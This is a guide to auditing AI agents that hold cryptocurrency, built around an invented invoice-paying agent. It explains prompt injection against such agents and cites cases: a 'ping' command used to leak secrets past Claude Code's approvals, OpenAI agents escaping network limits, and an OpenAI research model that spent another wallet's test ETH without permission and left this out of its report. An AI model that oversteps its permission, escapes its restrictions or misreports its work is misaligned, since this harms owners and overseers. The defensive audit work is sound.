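# Security audits of AI agents that hold cryptocurrency: what to examine from input to signed transaction, and what the report should state

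## How an AI agent moves cryptocurrency, and what an audit of it is

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots. The model receives a task and some information and picks an action, which ordinary software then carries out, for instance by sending an email or querying a database. Some agents can also spend cryptocurrency, digital money whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and no bank administers. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such agents, sorts them by how much control the user hands over. The simplest only answer questions about balances and prices. Others turn an explicit command, such as an order to swap one token for another, into a transaction. The most autonomous pursue a goal over many steps without a command for each payment.

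In a security audit of an AI agent that can make payments, someone who did not build the agent examines how its owner could lose money through it. The auditor follows the execution path, which is every step from what the agent reads to the transaction recorded on the blockchain. At each step, the auditor asks who could change the data, tests the control that should stop them, and records which attackers and failures the tests covered. The owner can then decide how much money to let the agent access.

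An AI agent's mistakes cost more when it moves cryptocurrency than when it operates most other software. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a review of 317 works, compares a blockchain transaction with an ordinary web request such as a weather lookup. A program can retry a lookup that returns wrong information, but a bad transaction is final and the loss is permanent. Such losses can happen without an attacker. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent $450,000 worth of tokens instead of the intended $100 tip.

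### The invoice agent, an invented example

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its bills. The company and all its figures are invented. Its wallet holds ETH, the Ethereum blockchain's own currency, and USDC, a token that Circle issues in exchange for US dollars and redeems at one dollar each.

| Part | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Task | Read invoices that arrive by email, pay ten known suppliers, swap tokens on one exchange |
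| Wallet | 200,000 USDC and 20 ETH at $2,500 each, $250,000 in all |
| Model | The company reaches it through a third-party router |
| Policy engine | Runs off the blockchain; caps payments and swaps at $5,000 each and $20,000 per calendar day |
| Allowance | The exchange has an unlimited USDC allowance |
| Key | Sits with a cloud signing service, which the company's software reaches with an API credential |

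The company has told its auditor about the caps. It has not mentioned any check on who receives the money.

### One payment in six steps

A supplier emails an invoice for 3,200 USDC.

1. The agent reads the invoice. Software fetches the email and adds its text to the model's context, the body of text from which the model produces its next output. The company's own instructions to the agent sit in the same context.
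2. The model proposes an action. Its output is a short structured request, in effect an order to pay 3,200 USDC to a certain address. The request comes back through the router, a service that passes text between the company and the model's provider, so the router's operator is in a position to read it or change it.
3. A tool connector builds the transaction. A connector is software that turns a model's request into a call to a wallet or another service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and outside tools. Here it finds the token's address on the blockchain, converts the amount into the token's smallest unit and lays out the fields.
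4. The policy engine checks the transaction. The engine is ordinary code outside the model that accepts or refuses each proposed transaction under fixed rules. The invoice is under the $5,000 cap, so the engine accepts it as long as the agent has spent no more than $16,800 already that day.
5. The signer signs. The signer is the component that holds or can use the private key, in this case the cloud service, which returns a signature when a request arrives with the right credential.
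6. The network executes the transaction, and the supplier's balance rises by 3,200 USDC.

Up to the fifth step, the company can stop the payment by switching something off. After that step, anyone with a copy of the signed transaction can send it to the network.

### Keys, calldata and allowances

A private key is a very large secret number. Software derives a public key from it, and the wallet's address from the public key. To sign a transaction, the signer combines the private key with the transaction's contents to produce a signature that any computer on the network can verify without learning the private key. If someone alters the amount afterwards, the signature no longer matches. Ethereum's documentation page *Transactions* describes the signature as proof that the transaction could only have come from the sender, which is true as long as nobody else can use the sender's private key.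 The network checks the signature and the balance, but it has no record of whether the company owed the payment. Algithami calls the private key a bearer asset because, like a banknote, it works for whoever has it.

Most of what the invoice agent does goes through smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. A contract can hold money and pay it out when someone calls one of its functions. USDC is itself a contract, consisting mainly of a list of addresses and their balances. To pay a supplier in USDC, the agent calls that contract's transfer function.

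The resulting transaction has the address of the USDC contract in its "to" field and zero in its "value" field, which counts ETH. The supplier's address and the amount appear only in the calldata, the part of a transaction that specifies which function a smart contract should run and with what values. *Transactions* decodes the calldata of a real token transfer. The first four bytes, a9059cbb in hexadecimal, select the transfer function. The next 32 bytes contain the recipient's address with zeros in front, and the last 32 contain the amount. For the 3,200 USDC invoice, the amount would be 3,200,000,000, because USDC counts in millionths of a dollar. A rule that checked only "to" and "value" could not distinguish a payment to the supplier from a payment to a thief. People make the same mistake when they approve hexadecimal data that nobody has decoded, which is known as blind signing.

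An allowance is a standing permission for another address to take tokens from a wallet. Exchanges ask for one so that their contract can collect the tokens it is about to swap. The owner signs one transaction naming the exchange's contract and a maximum, and the contract can then move tokens up to that maximum with no further signature. The invented company chose an unlimited allowance because it saves a transaction before each later swap. But if someone takes over the exchange's contract, or finds a flaw in it that lets them use the allowance, they can take all 200,000 USDC at once. The $20,000 daily cap would not prevent this, because the theft requires no new transaction from the wallet for the policy engine to check.

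### Why nobody can recall a settled payment

A broadcast transaction waits in a pool until a validator, one of the computers that maintain the chain, puts it in a block. Ethereum marks the block as justified and later as finalized. Changing a finalized block would take an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars, according to *Transactions*. Banks can often reverse a transfer that went to the wrong account, but Marino and Juels point out that blockchains are designed without such an intermediary. Even Circle, which issues the token USDC, warns its account holders that it cannot reverse or recall a USDC transaction once it has begun.

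Circle, the issuer of USDC, can freeze funds but can't return them. Its *USDC Terms* reserve a right to block addresses that it associates, at its sole discretion, with illegal activity. Under Circle's policy on denying access, a blocked address can neither send nor receive, so everything it holds stays where it is. Circle can block only whole addresses, not individual tokens, and a block helps only if the stolen money is still at the address. CryptoSlate's *Circle's USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* recounts criticism of Circle over the theft from Drift, a crypto trading platform, in which more than $280 million in USDC moved through over 100 transactions in roughly six hours. The 20 ETH in the example can't be frozen this way because ETH has no issuer. An auditor would do well to treat a successful freeze as luck and not list freezing as a control.

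### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when a model treats an attacker's text as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a tool's output, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. He attributes the weakness to the way models predict the next fragment of text from all the text so far, with no internal division between instructions and data. Database engineers could largely prevent SQL injection, an older attack, because a database can keep commands and data apart. He thinks developers may never manage the same for language models. In the invoice agent, a stranger's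 PDF and the company's own orders reach the model as one stream of text, so the stranger needs no password to influence it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of agent security, says a malicious document can redirect an agent's tool calls "without touching a single authentication boundary".

### What a clean contract audit is worth

In the cryptocurrency business, "audit" usually means a smart-contract audit. Reviewers read a contract's code and test it for flaws such as logic errors and improper access controls, both of which Romandini and colleagues list among the causes of large past losses. They check whether anyone can make the contract do something its designers meant to forbid, for example pay out another user's balance or run a function reserved for the administrator.

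Suppose an injected email leads the invoice agent's model to propose a payment of $4,900 to the attacker's address. The connector encodes the request correctly. The policy engine accepts it because the amount is within the cap, unless the engine also checks recipients. The signer then signs the transaction, and the USDC contract confirms that the wallet has the money and moves it, as its code prescribes. Reviewers could correctly find no defect in that contract, and the company would still lose $4,900, because the failures occurred earlier on the path, in parts a contract reviewer has no reason to examine. The company hasn't deployed a contract of its own, so a contract-only audit would cover only other people's code.

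That reading is still useful for the exchange's contract, because the unlimited allowance means a defect there could put the whole USDC balance at risk. It is also useful in systems that have a smart-contract wallet, which is a program on the blockchain that can enforce rules before it pays. Those spending rules are contract code, so a defect in them is a defect in the agent's main control.

### The model as an untrusted component

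If a valid call can be harmful, and a stranger's text can manipulate the model that produces it, then something other than the model has to control which payments go through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and a few security firms, makes the fullest case for this. It proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats the programs it runs, enforcing limits from outside without assuming that the program is well behaved. The argument for the system's security should still hold if someone replaces the model.

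The paper uses an established term, the trusted computing base, for the parts that must work correctly. These include the policy and the reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action under that policy. The monitor must check every action that matters before it happens, with no way to bypass the check. Security engineers call this complete mediation.

In the invoice agent, the policy engine is the reference monitor. The emails, the model and the router are untrusted, and the signer is trusted. Tools such as the connector normally count as untrusted, except for any part that enforcement depends on. Enforcement would depend on the connector if the policy engine relied on the connector's summary of a transaction instead of decoding the calldata itself. To check for complete mediation, the auditor looks for any route by which money can leave without passing through the policy engine.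 The unlimited allowance is already such a route, and a copy of the signing credential on the connector's machine would be another.

Many designs put the check in the wrong place by this standard. The reference architecture that Romandini and colleagues assembled from existing systems has safety validation inside the agent layer, next to planning and reasoning. A second language model used as the validator there adds some protection, but according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, it is open to the same kind of manipulation as the first.

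The paper gives two reasons for not letting a model authorize actions alone. First, instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so permission that depends on a model's reading of them is unreliable. Second, a model's behaviour can vary from run to run, or change when an attacker adjusts the input. The paper supports this with eleven real attacks on agents. In one, Claude Code, a programming agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for the network command "ping", which an injected instruction used to leak secrets. The researchers chose the eleven cases themselves, so the cases show that old security principles explain known failures but are weaker evidence of how many future failures those principles would prevent. The ping case also shows that controls outside the model can fail, because the approval requirement was such a control and did not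 cover ping.

There are few direct experiments. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against rules outside the agent's model. An attack designed to beat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time on average, no better than the standard attack's 4.2%. Progent also made the agent less useful, lowering its utility score on one set of tasks from 47.5% to 20.8%. The study calls the contrast with defences inside the model suggestive and not conclusive, which seems right given that it tested a single hand-made attack against Progent's design.

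A more serious objection is that a capable enough agent will escape any restrictions placed on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how OpenAI's agents, under evaluation with some safeguards off, used a shared package service to get past network restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper attributes the escape to incomplete restrictions, because the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. That explanation is fair, but restrictions can look complete on a diagram and still leave a route out, which is a good reason for an auditor to test the routes as well as read about them.

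Making the model more resistant to manipulation still helps. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with its outside protections switched off, withstood the study's strongest attack in 66% of test scenarios, compared with 1% for the earlier Gemini 3.6 Flash. No model tested was fully robust. In the wallet example, the policy engine limits what a manipulated model can spend through the payment route to $20,000 in a calendar day, and a more resistant model is manipulated less often.

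The model may also catch problems that no rule can express. Payments are fairly easy for a policy engine to check because code can compare the token, amount and recipient, but no field records whether the work was done. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what its owner intended, and lists this as an open research problem. If one of the ten real suppliers bills $4,900 for a job worth $3,200, the invoice is under the cap and would also pass a check on the recipient, so only the model or a person reading the invoice could notice the overcharge.

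## Setting the scope: what to map and which threats to assume

Before testing anything, the auditor and the company must agree on what the system consists of. This is harder for an agent than for a smart contract, whose code sits at one address where anyone can read it. The invoice agent depends on a model and a router that outside companies run, and on a prompt and settings that an employee can edit in a minute. The first working stage of the audit produces a fixed list of components, a map of who can move the money, a diagram of how data reaches the agent, and a list of attackers and failures to assume. The later tests of keys, prompts, software and spending rules start from these documents.

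### What to obtain and fix by version

A test result holds only for the version tested, so for each part of the system, the auditor records an identifier that someone else could check a year later. For a file, this is usually a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change.

- **Model identifier:** the exact version and not just the family name, with the provider, the model's settings and the router's configuration.
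- **System prompt:** the full text of the company's standing instructions to the model, plus any template that software wraps around an incoming email.
- **Tools:** each tool's permissions and description, the connector's version, and the versions of the packages it depends on. The model reads the descriptions, so a changed description can change its behaviour.
- **Memory store:** a copy of whatever the agent keeps between tasks, and a list of everything that can write to it.
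- **Policy settings:** the values in force, the code that applies them, and the names of the people who can change either.
- **Contracts:** the chain, address and code of each contract the agent calls, and whether anyone can replace the code behind that address.
- **Signer configuration:** the credentials the signing service accepts, any rules it enforces itself, and its administrators.
- **Deployed addresses:** the wallet, the token, the exchange and the ten suppliers, copied from the running system and not from its documentation.

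The company knows which model it requested, but the router could pass the request to a different one. The auditor should therefore record the model's name as the company's claim unless the provider can confirm it.

Memory and tools can also make a careful test misleading. *Auditing software when the software has a brain* (2026), an article by the audit firm QuillAudits, describes attacks in which text planted in an agent's memory takes effect several sessions later. Tests that start with an empty memory would miss these attacks, so the auditor asks whether the invoice agent keeps notes about suppliers between invoices. The article also warns that some agents load components while running, so an attacker can replace a component after it has passed the audit.

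The auditor will not get everything on the list, because the company can't hand over the router's servers or the inner workings of the provider's model. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), divides responsibility by who controls what. Model developers work on resistance to prompt injection, for example, while the businesses that deploy agents restrict access and keep logs. When auditors can't examine a part, they can assume that it fails and examine the next control the company owns. For the invoice agent, this means treating the router as hostile and checking what the policy engine would do with a payment the router had made up.

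### The authority map

An authority map lists everyone and everything that can move the money, how much each could move, and what limits them. Zealynx's *AI Agents Holding Crypto Wallets*, another audit firm's account of its method, starts with this map and includes every wallet, signer, connector and allowance. It also includes relayers (services that submit transactions on someone else's behalf), though the invoice agent has none.

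An auditor can build the map by asking what could make each asset leave the wallet, then who or what controls each of those things, and repeating the second question until the answers are people or outside companies. Repeating it matters because a spending limit doesn't stop someone who can change it. Algithami counts spending limits and lists of permitted recipients among the assets to protect, along with the keys.

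| Who or what | What it could move | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | USDC and ETH, through the policy engine | $5,000 per payment or swap, $20,000 per calendar day |
| The router's operator | The same, by changing the model's output | The same caps |
| The tool connector | The same, by changing the transaction | The same caps, if the engine decodes the calldata itself |
| The exchange's contract | All 200,000 USDC | Nothing, because the allowance is unlimited |
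| Anyone with the API credential | All $250,000 | Only rules that the signing service enforces itself |
| The signing service's administrators | All $250,000 | The service's internal controls |
| Staff who can edit the policy settings | All $250,000, by raising the caps and then submitting invoices | Unknown until the company says who approves changes |

The company described its wallet as capped at $20,000 a day, but the last four rows are outside that cap because the caps are part of the company's software and the key itself can sign anything. Algithami's classification of agents depends on this difference between what the software allows and what the key can sign. In what he calls delegated execution, code on the blockchain limits the agent to a narrow permission. In autonomous signing, the agent can have transactions signed without approval for each one, and safety depends on custody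 of the key and on controls around the signer. The invoice agent belongs in the second group, although its owner might describe it as having limited permission.

The map also shows a gap in the company's description. Its caps cover payments and swaps, but the company has not said whether they cover a transaction that grants a new allowance, which moves no money when it executes. Zealynx lists such approvals among the main ways these systems fail, because people treat them as harmless setup. The auditor marks the question as open, to be answered when testing the spending rules.

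The auditor can check existing allowances without relying on the company, because the token contract records them publicly. However, some tokens, including USDC, also let an owner grant an allowance by signing a message off the blockchain, and that message does not appear on the blockchain until someone submits it. To look for signed messages that have not been submitted, the auditor needs the signing service's logs.

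### The data-flow diagram

A stranger who emails an invoice has no credential and doesn't appear on the authority map, but their text still reaches the model. A data-flow diagram includes the stranger because it shows where data comes from and where it goes. The auditor then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or authority passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. In this diagram of the invoice agent, each numbered double arrow crosses a trust boundary.

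```
Email sender     ==1==>  Mail software --> Model's context --> Router --> Model
Model, router    ==2==>  Tool connector
Node service     ==3==>  Tool connector
Tool connector   ==4==>  Policy engine
Policy engine    ==5==>  Signer --> Blockchain
Company staff    ==6==>  Policy settings, signing credential
```

The node service is an outside company whose computers the connector uses to read the blockchain, for instance to find a token's address or the current price on the exchange.

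For each numbered arrow, the auditor asks who can send data along it and what checks the data on arrival. Anyone who knows the company's email address can send data along arrow 1, and the company has mentioned no check there. The policy engine checks the amount at arrow 4, and the signing service checks the credential at arrow 5. Any other machine that holds a copy of the credential therefore needs its own arrow to the signing service.

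Algithami lists five boundaries where incidents cluster: between the user and the agent, the agent and the model's provider, the agent and its tools, the agent and the signer, and the signed transaction and the network. He considers the boundary with tools especially fragile because of indirect prompt injection. His list is useful for checking a first draft, but it has no separate boundary for the staff who change settings. An auditor who copied it would leave out arrow 6 and everyone who could raise the caps.

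### The attackers to assume

For each kind of attacker, the auditor writes down what access they start with and which rows of the map they could reach.

**An outsider who writes text the agent reads** needs only an email account to attack the invoice agent, and can use it to trigger any transaction the policy engine would approve. Other agents read token names or web pages, which an attacker can also write. Where a person approves payments, the attacker can also target that person. Algithami describes an attacker who gets an agent to propose a run of ordinary payments until the approvers stop reading them closely, then submits one with a different address.

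**A malicious user** is someone whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow, but who misuses that access. In the example, this might be a clerk in the accounts department who tells the agent to pay a false invoice. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection wouldn't prevent this, because the clerk's text is a genuine instruction. The control has to be a rule about what each user may ask for. If the agent is open to the public, the auditor has to assume that any user could be malicious.

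**A compromised software supplier** could be the maker of the connector, the operator of the router, or the author of a package that the connector or router depends on. Zealynx points out that a malicious connector doesn't need to steal the key if it can replace the recipient's address before the transaction reaches the signer. The model's reasoning would look normal throughout such an attack.

**An insider** starts with real credentials. Algithami uses the term broadly, to include negligent as well as malicious insiders, and staff at the companies that keep keys or run blockchain nodes. The last three rows of the authority map show where an insider could do the most damage to the invented company. An employee who raises the daily cap for a busy week and forgets to lower it weakens the wallet without meaning to.

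**An adversary acting on the blockchain** watches transactions that are waiting to be included in a block. When the company swaps tokens, this adversary can trade just before and after the swap, so the company gets a worse price and the adversary keeps the difference. A payment of 3,200 USDC isn't exposed to this attack because it involves no exchange price. The same adversary can publish a worthless token under a familiar name, or a contract whose code they later replace.

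### The agent with no attacker present

An agent can also lose money when nobody is attacking it, sometimes through ordinary mistakes. If the invoice agent mistakes a supplier's reminder for a new bill, the company pays 3,200 USDC twice, and both payments are within the caps. The causes of harmful actions listed by the Frontier Model Forum include errors that build up over a long task and harmless requests that an agent carries out in a way the user didn't intend.

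In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case of this second kind that involved a wallet. A research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family had to update a crypto trading prototype and deploy contracts on Sepolia, a network where developers test with tokens that have no market value. Deploying a contract costs a fee, but OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any account it might find, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. On 26 June, after failing to get free test tokens, the model paid the fee from somebody else's wallet.

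The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that, in its logged reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then decided that spending the tokens was acceptable, partly because they had no real-world value. Its final report said the task was complete and left out the spending. Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the spending 91 days later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs. OpenAI concluded that a model can act on its own estimate of the harm and disregard whether the account's owner has given permission.

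The incident was small, and the model spent only network fees and transferred no tokens to another wallet, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*. Because the model's reasoning relied partly on the tokens being worthless, the case is weak evidence that it would have spent real money. The public account also comes only from OpenAI, and the report omits the amount and the wallet's address, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*. Engadget writes that the agent hid what it did, but quotes OpenAI as saying only that the model did not disclose it, which may or may not have been deliberate.

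Even so, the case should change what an auditor puts in scope. A policy engine like the invented company's would not have stopped the spending, because it checks only transactions from the company's wallet, and a transaction signed with another key would never reach it. The auditor therefore needs to ask what else the agent could reach, including other credentials on the same machine and any part of the internet it has no reason to contact. OpenAI responded by adding protections to keep models off the live internet in similar tests, and alerts to security staff if one gets through. The invoice agent needs some internet access, so the company would have to list the services it may contact and block the rest.

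An agent's summary of its own work can omit things it did, so the auditor doesn't accept the summary as a record and asks for logs that the agent can't write or edit.

### What the available frameworks catch

An auditor can start from published lists of threats. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 experts and practitioners contributed. Two academic surveys from 2026 list threats specific to agents that handle money. Algithami's has seven classes of attack, and *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve routes by which a fault in one part of a system causes harm in another. Audit firms such as Zealynx also publish their own checklists.

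| Framework | What it catches for a wallet | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's top ten | Hijacked goals, compromised suppliers, rogue agents | No heading on allowances or on the order of transactions |
| Algithami's seven classes | Changes between approval and signature, reused signatures, trading against a pending swap | An agent that oversteps with no attacker |
| Mao and colleagues' twelve routes | False data from tools, altered transactions, corrupted plugins | The same |
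| Zealynx's checklist | Recipients, allowances, the exact transaction, the largest loss | Accounts that the agent finds for itself |

OWASP's list comes closest to covering the OpenAI incident. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's tenth entry as compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. This fits only loosely, since the research model seems to have been trying to finish its task. The two surveys omit such cases because of how they built their lists. All five of Algithami's adversaries are outside parties or insiders. Mao and colleagues took pairs of layers and asked whether compromising one could harm the other, which assumes that a layer has been compromised. They mention evidence that trading agents can drift into market manipulation while pursuing only profit, but none of their twelve routes covers this.

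Algithami numbers his classes differently in the text and in the summary table. In the text, the third class is attacks that get around the policy, for instance through a second route to the signer. In the table and the detailed discussion that follows, the third class is software that alters a transaction after approval, and no class covers getting around the policy. Attacks that get around the policy are the most important category for the invoice agent because they include the unlimited allowance, and an auditor who used the table as a checklist could miss them. An auditor who wrote "class 3" in a report would also leave readers unsure which class was meant.

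An audit of a small payment agent doesn't need to cover all twelve routes. Mao and colleagues consider four of them the most immediate risks: injected text that causes a payment, false data from a tool, a tool that alters the transaction, and a corrupted plugin. All four apply to the invoice agent, unlike a route such as collusion among the agents that decide when to release money from escrow. The categories can also be hard to apply. When two coders separately labelled 30 examples, their agreement was high on 17 (0.87, where 1 is perfect), but at least one coder left a label blank on each of the other 13.

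Zealynx's checklist is the most practical for this example because it lists what a treasury agent should be allowed to do. The agent should pay only pre-approved recipients, need two approvals for payments above set thresholds, and never grant unlimited allowances. The invoice agent breaks the rule on allowances, and the company has not said whether it pays only pre-approved recipients. Zealynx sells these audits and gives no results from using the checklist, so the questions have to be judged on whether they make sense, and those about recipients and allowances plainly do. A reasonable plan would use those questions for the wallet, OWASP's list for the agent and Algithami's classes for the blockchain, and add an item for an agent that exceeds its permission.

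### Does an audit method exist?

QuillAudits wrote in May 2026 that "there is no established methodology yet" for auditing agents on blockchains. It says founders who hire auditors get a review of the contracts, while the model's infrastructure, memory, plugins, router and prompts typically get no formal review. It offers no survey to support "typically", and it sells audits, so it benefits if clients believe their existing audits are incomplete.

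Methods for at least part of the work already existed. More than a year earlier, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) proposed MAESTRO, a way to look for threats layer by layer. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* followed in April 2025. Its worked examples, which *Case Studies* summarises, include an agent that handles expense claims, agents built with the ElizaOS software, and MCP. The expense agent closely resembles the invoice agent. The examples are plausible scenarios, not real incidents, and an auditor would have to adapt them.

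Trail of Bits, a security company, audited the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser using threat modelling and adversarial testing. It found four prompt injection techniques that could extract a user's private Gmail data. Untrusted text can lead to harmful actions in a similar way in agents that hold cryptocurrency, even though Comet's assistant isn't a wallet.

The evidence that supports QuillAudits is more about testing than scoping. The Frontier Model Forum says many problems in agent security lack standard benchmarks or adversarial testing methods. Mao and colleagues say that no existing framework covers the whole system, from the model to settlement and regulation, and that general agent benchmarks omit attacks specific to finance. Both surveys propose new benchmarks as future work.

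QuillAudits is therefore right only if "established" means a standard that auditors share, with agreed tests and an agreed threshold for passing. Since 2025, auditors have had procedures for mapping a system and listing its threats. But two competent firms could still run different tests on the same agent and reach different verdicts, so a client can't learn much from the word "audited" without knowing which components and attackers the audit covered.

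### When only the contracts are in scope

If the invented company orders only a smart-contract audit, the review covers just one of the seven rows in the authority map, the exchange's contract, and only the attacker acting on the blockchain.

Even that row is only partly covered. The size of this company's allowance is stored in the USDC contract's records, not in the exchange's code. An unlimited allowance is valid, so the reviewer could pass both contracts without learning that the company had granted one.

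Trail of Bits attributes the $1.5 billion theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, to gaps in operational security, meaning the way people and machines handled the wallet. A review limited to contract code would not cover such gaps. Trail of Bits argues that threat modelling could have found them beforehand, though it sells threat modelling and made this judgement in hindsight.

A company that can afford only a contract review can still have someone fill in an authority map, which requires no attack testing. In the example, the map would have shown the unlimited allowance, and the company could then have reduced it with a single transaction.

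## Auditing the keys: who and what can produce a signature

The invoice agent's authority map shows that anyone with the API credential can move all $250,000 unless the signing service enforces its own rules. The auditor has to find out whether it does, and who could get the credential. Ethereum accepts any valid signature, so the auditor has to list every person, program and machine that can obtain one, including those without access to the private key.

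### Seven ways to hold an agent's key

In the simplest design, the key is stored as plain text, usually in a settings file or an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts). The agent's software reads the key and computes signatures itself. If the key file is encrypted, the software uses a password to decrypt the key into memory at startup, then signs in the same way. The agent has to restart without a person present, so the password is often stored on the same machine. Encryption then helps mainly when someone steals only the key file.

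A cloud key service keeps the key in its own hardware and returns a signature when the company's software sends a request with a credential. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor, can do a similar job on an ordinary server. The TEE holds the key and a small signing program. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, and the rest of the machine can only pass requests in and take signatures out. According to Glama's *AI Agent Wallet Security Best Practices*, the exchange Coinbase built a wallet service around TEEs in 2025, with keys that Coinbase's own infrastructure can't read. Glama is a secondary source, so an auditor would want evidence of this from Coinbase.

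Several parties can also share one key. In multi-party computation (MPC), each party holds a share, and a minimum number of them, say two out of three, run a protocol that produces an ordinary signature. As Algithami explains, the protocol never reconstructs the key in one place.

With a custodial account, a business such as an exchange keeps the coins under its own keys and owes the customer a balance. The agent requests a withdrawal and the custodian signs it. A session key is a temporary key that the agent holds and signs with. It works only with a smart-contract wallet, whose code checks the signature, the key's limits and its expiry date before paying.

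The designs differ most in what happens when an attacker takes over the agent's host, the machine that runs its software.

| Design | What the attacker gains | What the owner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key | A permanent copy of the key | Everything on the host, and everyone who can read its backups |
| Encrypted file | The same, after finding the password or reading the program's memory | The password and the place where the software finds it |
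| Cloud key service | Any signature the credential can request, until someone revokes it | The provider, and the administrators of the company's cloud account |
| TEE | Any signature the program inside is willing to produce | The chip maker, the program inside, and anyone with physical access |
| Split key | One share, and the ability to ask the other parties to sign | The other parties' independence and their checks on each request |
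| Custodial account | Any withdrawal the account's credential allows | The custodian's honesty, solvency and withdrawal checks |
| Session key | Any payment within the key's limits, until it expires or the owner cancels it | The wallet's code, and whoever holds the owner's key |

Attackers can quickly steal keys stored on the host. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) cites a case in which an email containing injected instructions extracted private keys from OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, in under five minutes. The paper proposes moving keys into dedicated hardware, but warns that this alone only changes the attack from reading the key to convincing the agent to use it. The paper covers code and document signing, not wallets, but the warning applies equally to payments.

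The protection that hardware adds therefore depends on what it checks. Algithami thinks its main value comes from a signer that checks the limits, recipient, function and deadline of each transaction and refuses any that break the policy. Many general-purpose key services can't do this for Ethereum because the caller sends them only a hash of the transaction, which doesn't reveal the recipient or amount. Split keys have a similar weakness if the second party signs every request automatically, because an attacker on the agent's host can then get a signature by requesting one.

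### Searching for copies of the key

The auditor first searches prompts, logs, the agent's memory store, backups and crash reports, where keys end up by accident. An Ethereum private key is 32 bytes long, or 64 hexadecimal digits. A recovery phrase, from which software can regenerate the key, is usually 12 or 24 words from a fixed list of 2,048. Both are easy to search for, but transaction hashes also have 64 hexadecimal digits, so a wallet's logs will contain many harmless matches. A script can find the real keys by treating each match as a private key, computing its address and comparing that with the wallet's address. The script should report only the location of each key it finds, so that the audit's files don't contain another copy of the key.

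Pattern searches miss keys that software has re-encoded or split. On a test copy of the system, the auditor can replace the real secret with a distinctive dummy, process some invoices, force a crash, and look for the dummy everywhere the system writes data. Some of those places are outside the company, because whatever enters the invoice agent's context passes through the router to the model's provider, and either may store it. If a real key has ever appeared in a prompt, the company can't confirm that every copy is gone and should replace the key.

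In the example, the search finds no copy of the private key, which has never left the cloud service. It does find copies of the API credential, one in the settings of the server that runs the policy engine, where the company expected it, and another in every nightly backup of that server.

### What the agent's own tools can read

A tool that reads files or runs shell commands can bring a secret into the model's context, and an injected instruction could then make the model send it out. The auditor calls each tool directly, with the permissions it has in normal use, and tries to read settings files, environment variables and the memory of other programs. Asking the model to try this is a poor test, because it may refuse during the audit and comply later.

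Many rented cloud servers offer a metadata service, a local address where programs on the machine collect temporary credentials for the cloud account. The auditor should test whether the agent can reach it, since a tool that fetches web pages may be able to. The tool that the invoice agent uses to open PDF attachments should be tested too, because if it accepts any path on the disk, it can also open a settings file. The auditor also notes any credentials that don't belong to the company, like the one OpenAI's research model used.

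### Export and recovery functions

Owners lose devices and forget passwords, so most key systems include a way to copy or replace the key. A thief could use any of these functions to steal the money, so the auditor lists each one, who can start it, and what proof of identity it requires.

If a cloud service holds the key, the list of what can produce a signature includes exports, backups and, if the company imported the key, the original copy. If the key is split, the list includes the procedure for replacing a lost share, since someone who can enrol new devices might collect enough shares to sign. A smart-contract wallet may allow designated guardians to appoint a new owner. If a TEE held the only copy of a key, the money would be lost when the machine failed, so a backup probably exists, and the auditor asks what protects it.

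Custodial accounts often use email for password resets. If the agent reads the mailbox that receives the reset message, an attacker who can inject instructions might be able to complete the reset.

The auditor should also have the company rehearse its recovery procedure with a test wallet. A procedure that nobody can start is safe from thieves, but it could leave the whole balance inaccessible. In the invoice example, the cloud service has no export function, but the administrators of the company's cloud account can delete the key. They would gain nothing by deleting it, but the company would permanently lose access to its $250,000.

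### Credentials that can request a signature

A thief with a credential for the signing service can sign anything the service will sign for that credential. If the service has no rules of its own, the thief can sign anything, just as if they had a copy of the private key. The auditor therefore treats such a credential like the key and asks the same questions about it: where copies exist, who can read them, and what could leak them. The same applies to an exchange account's API credential, a login that can create new credentials, and any internal service that passes requests to the signer without checking who sent them.

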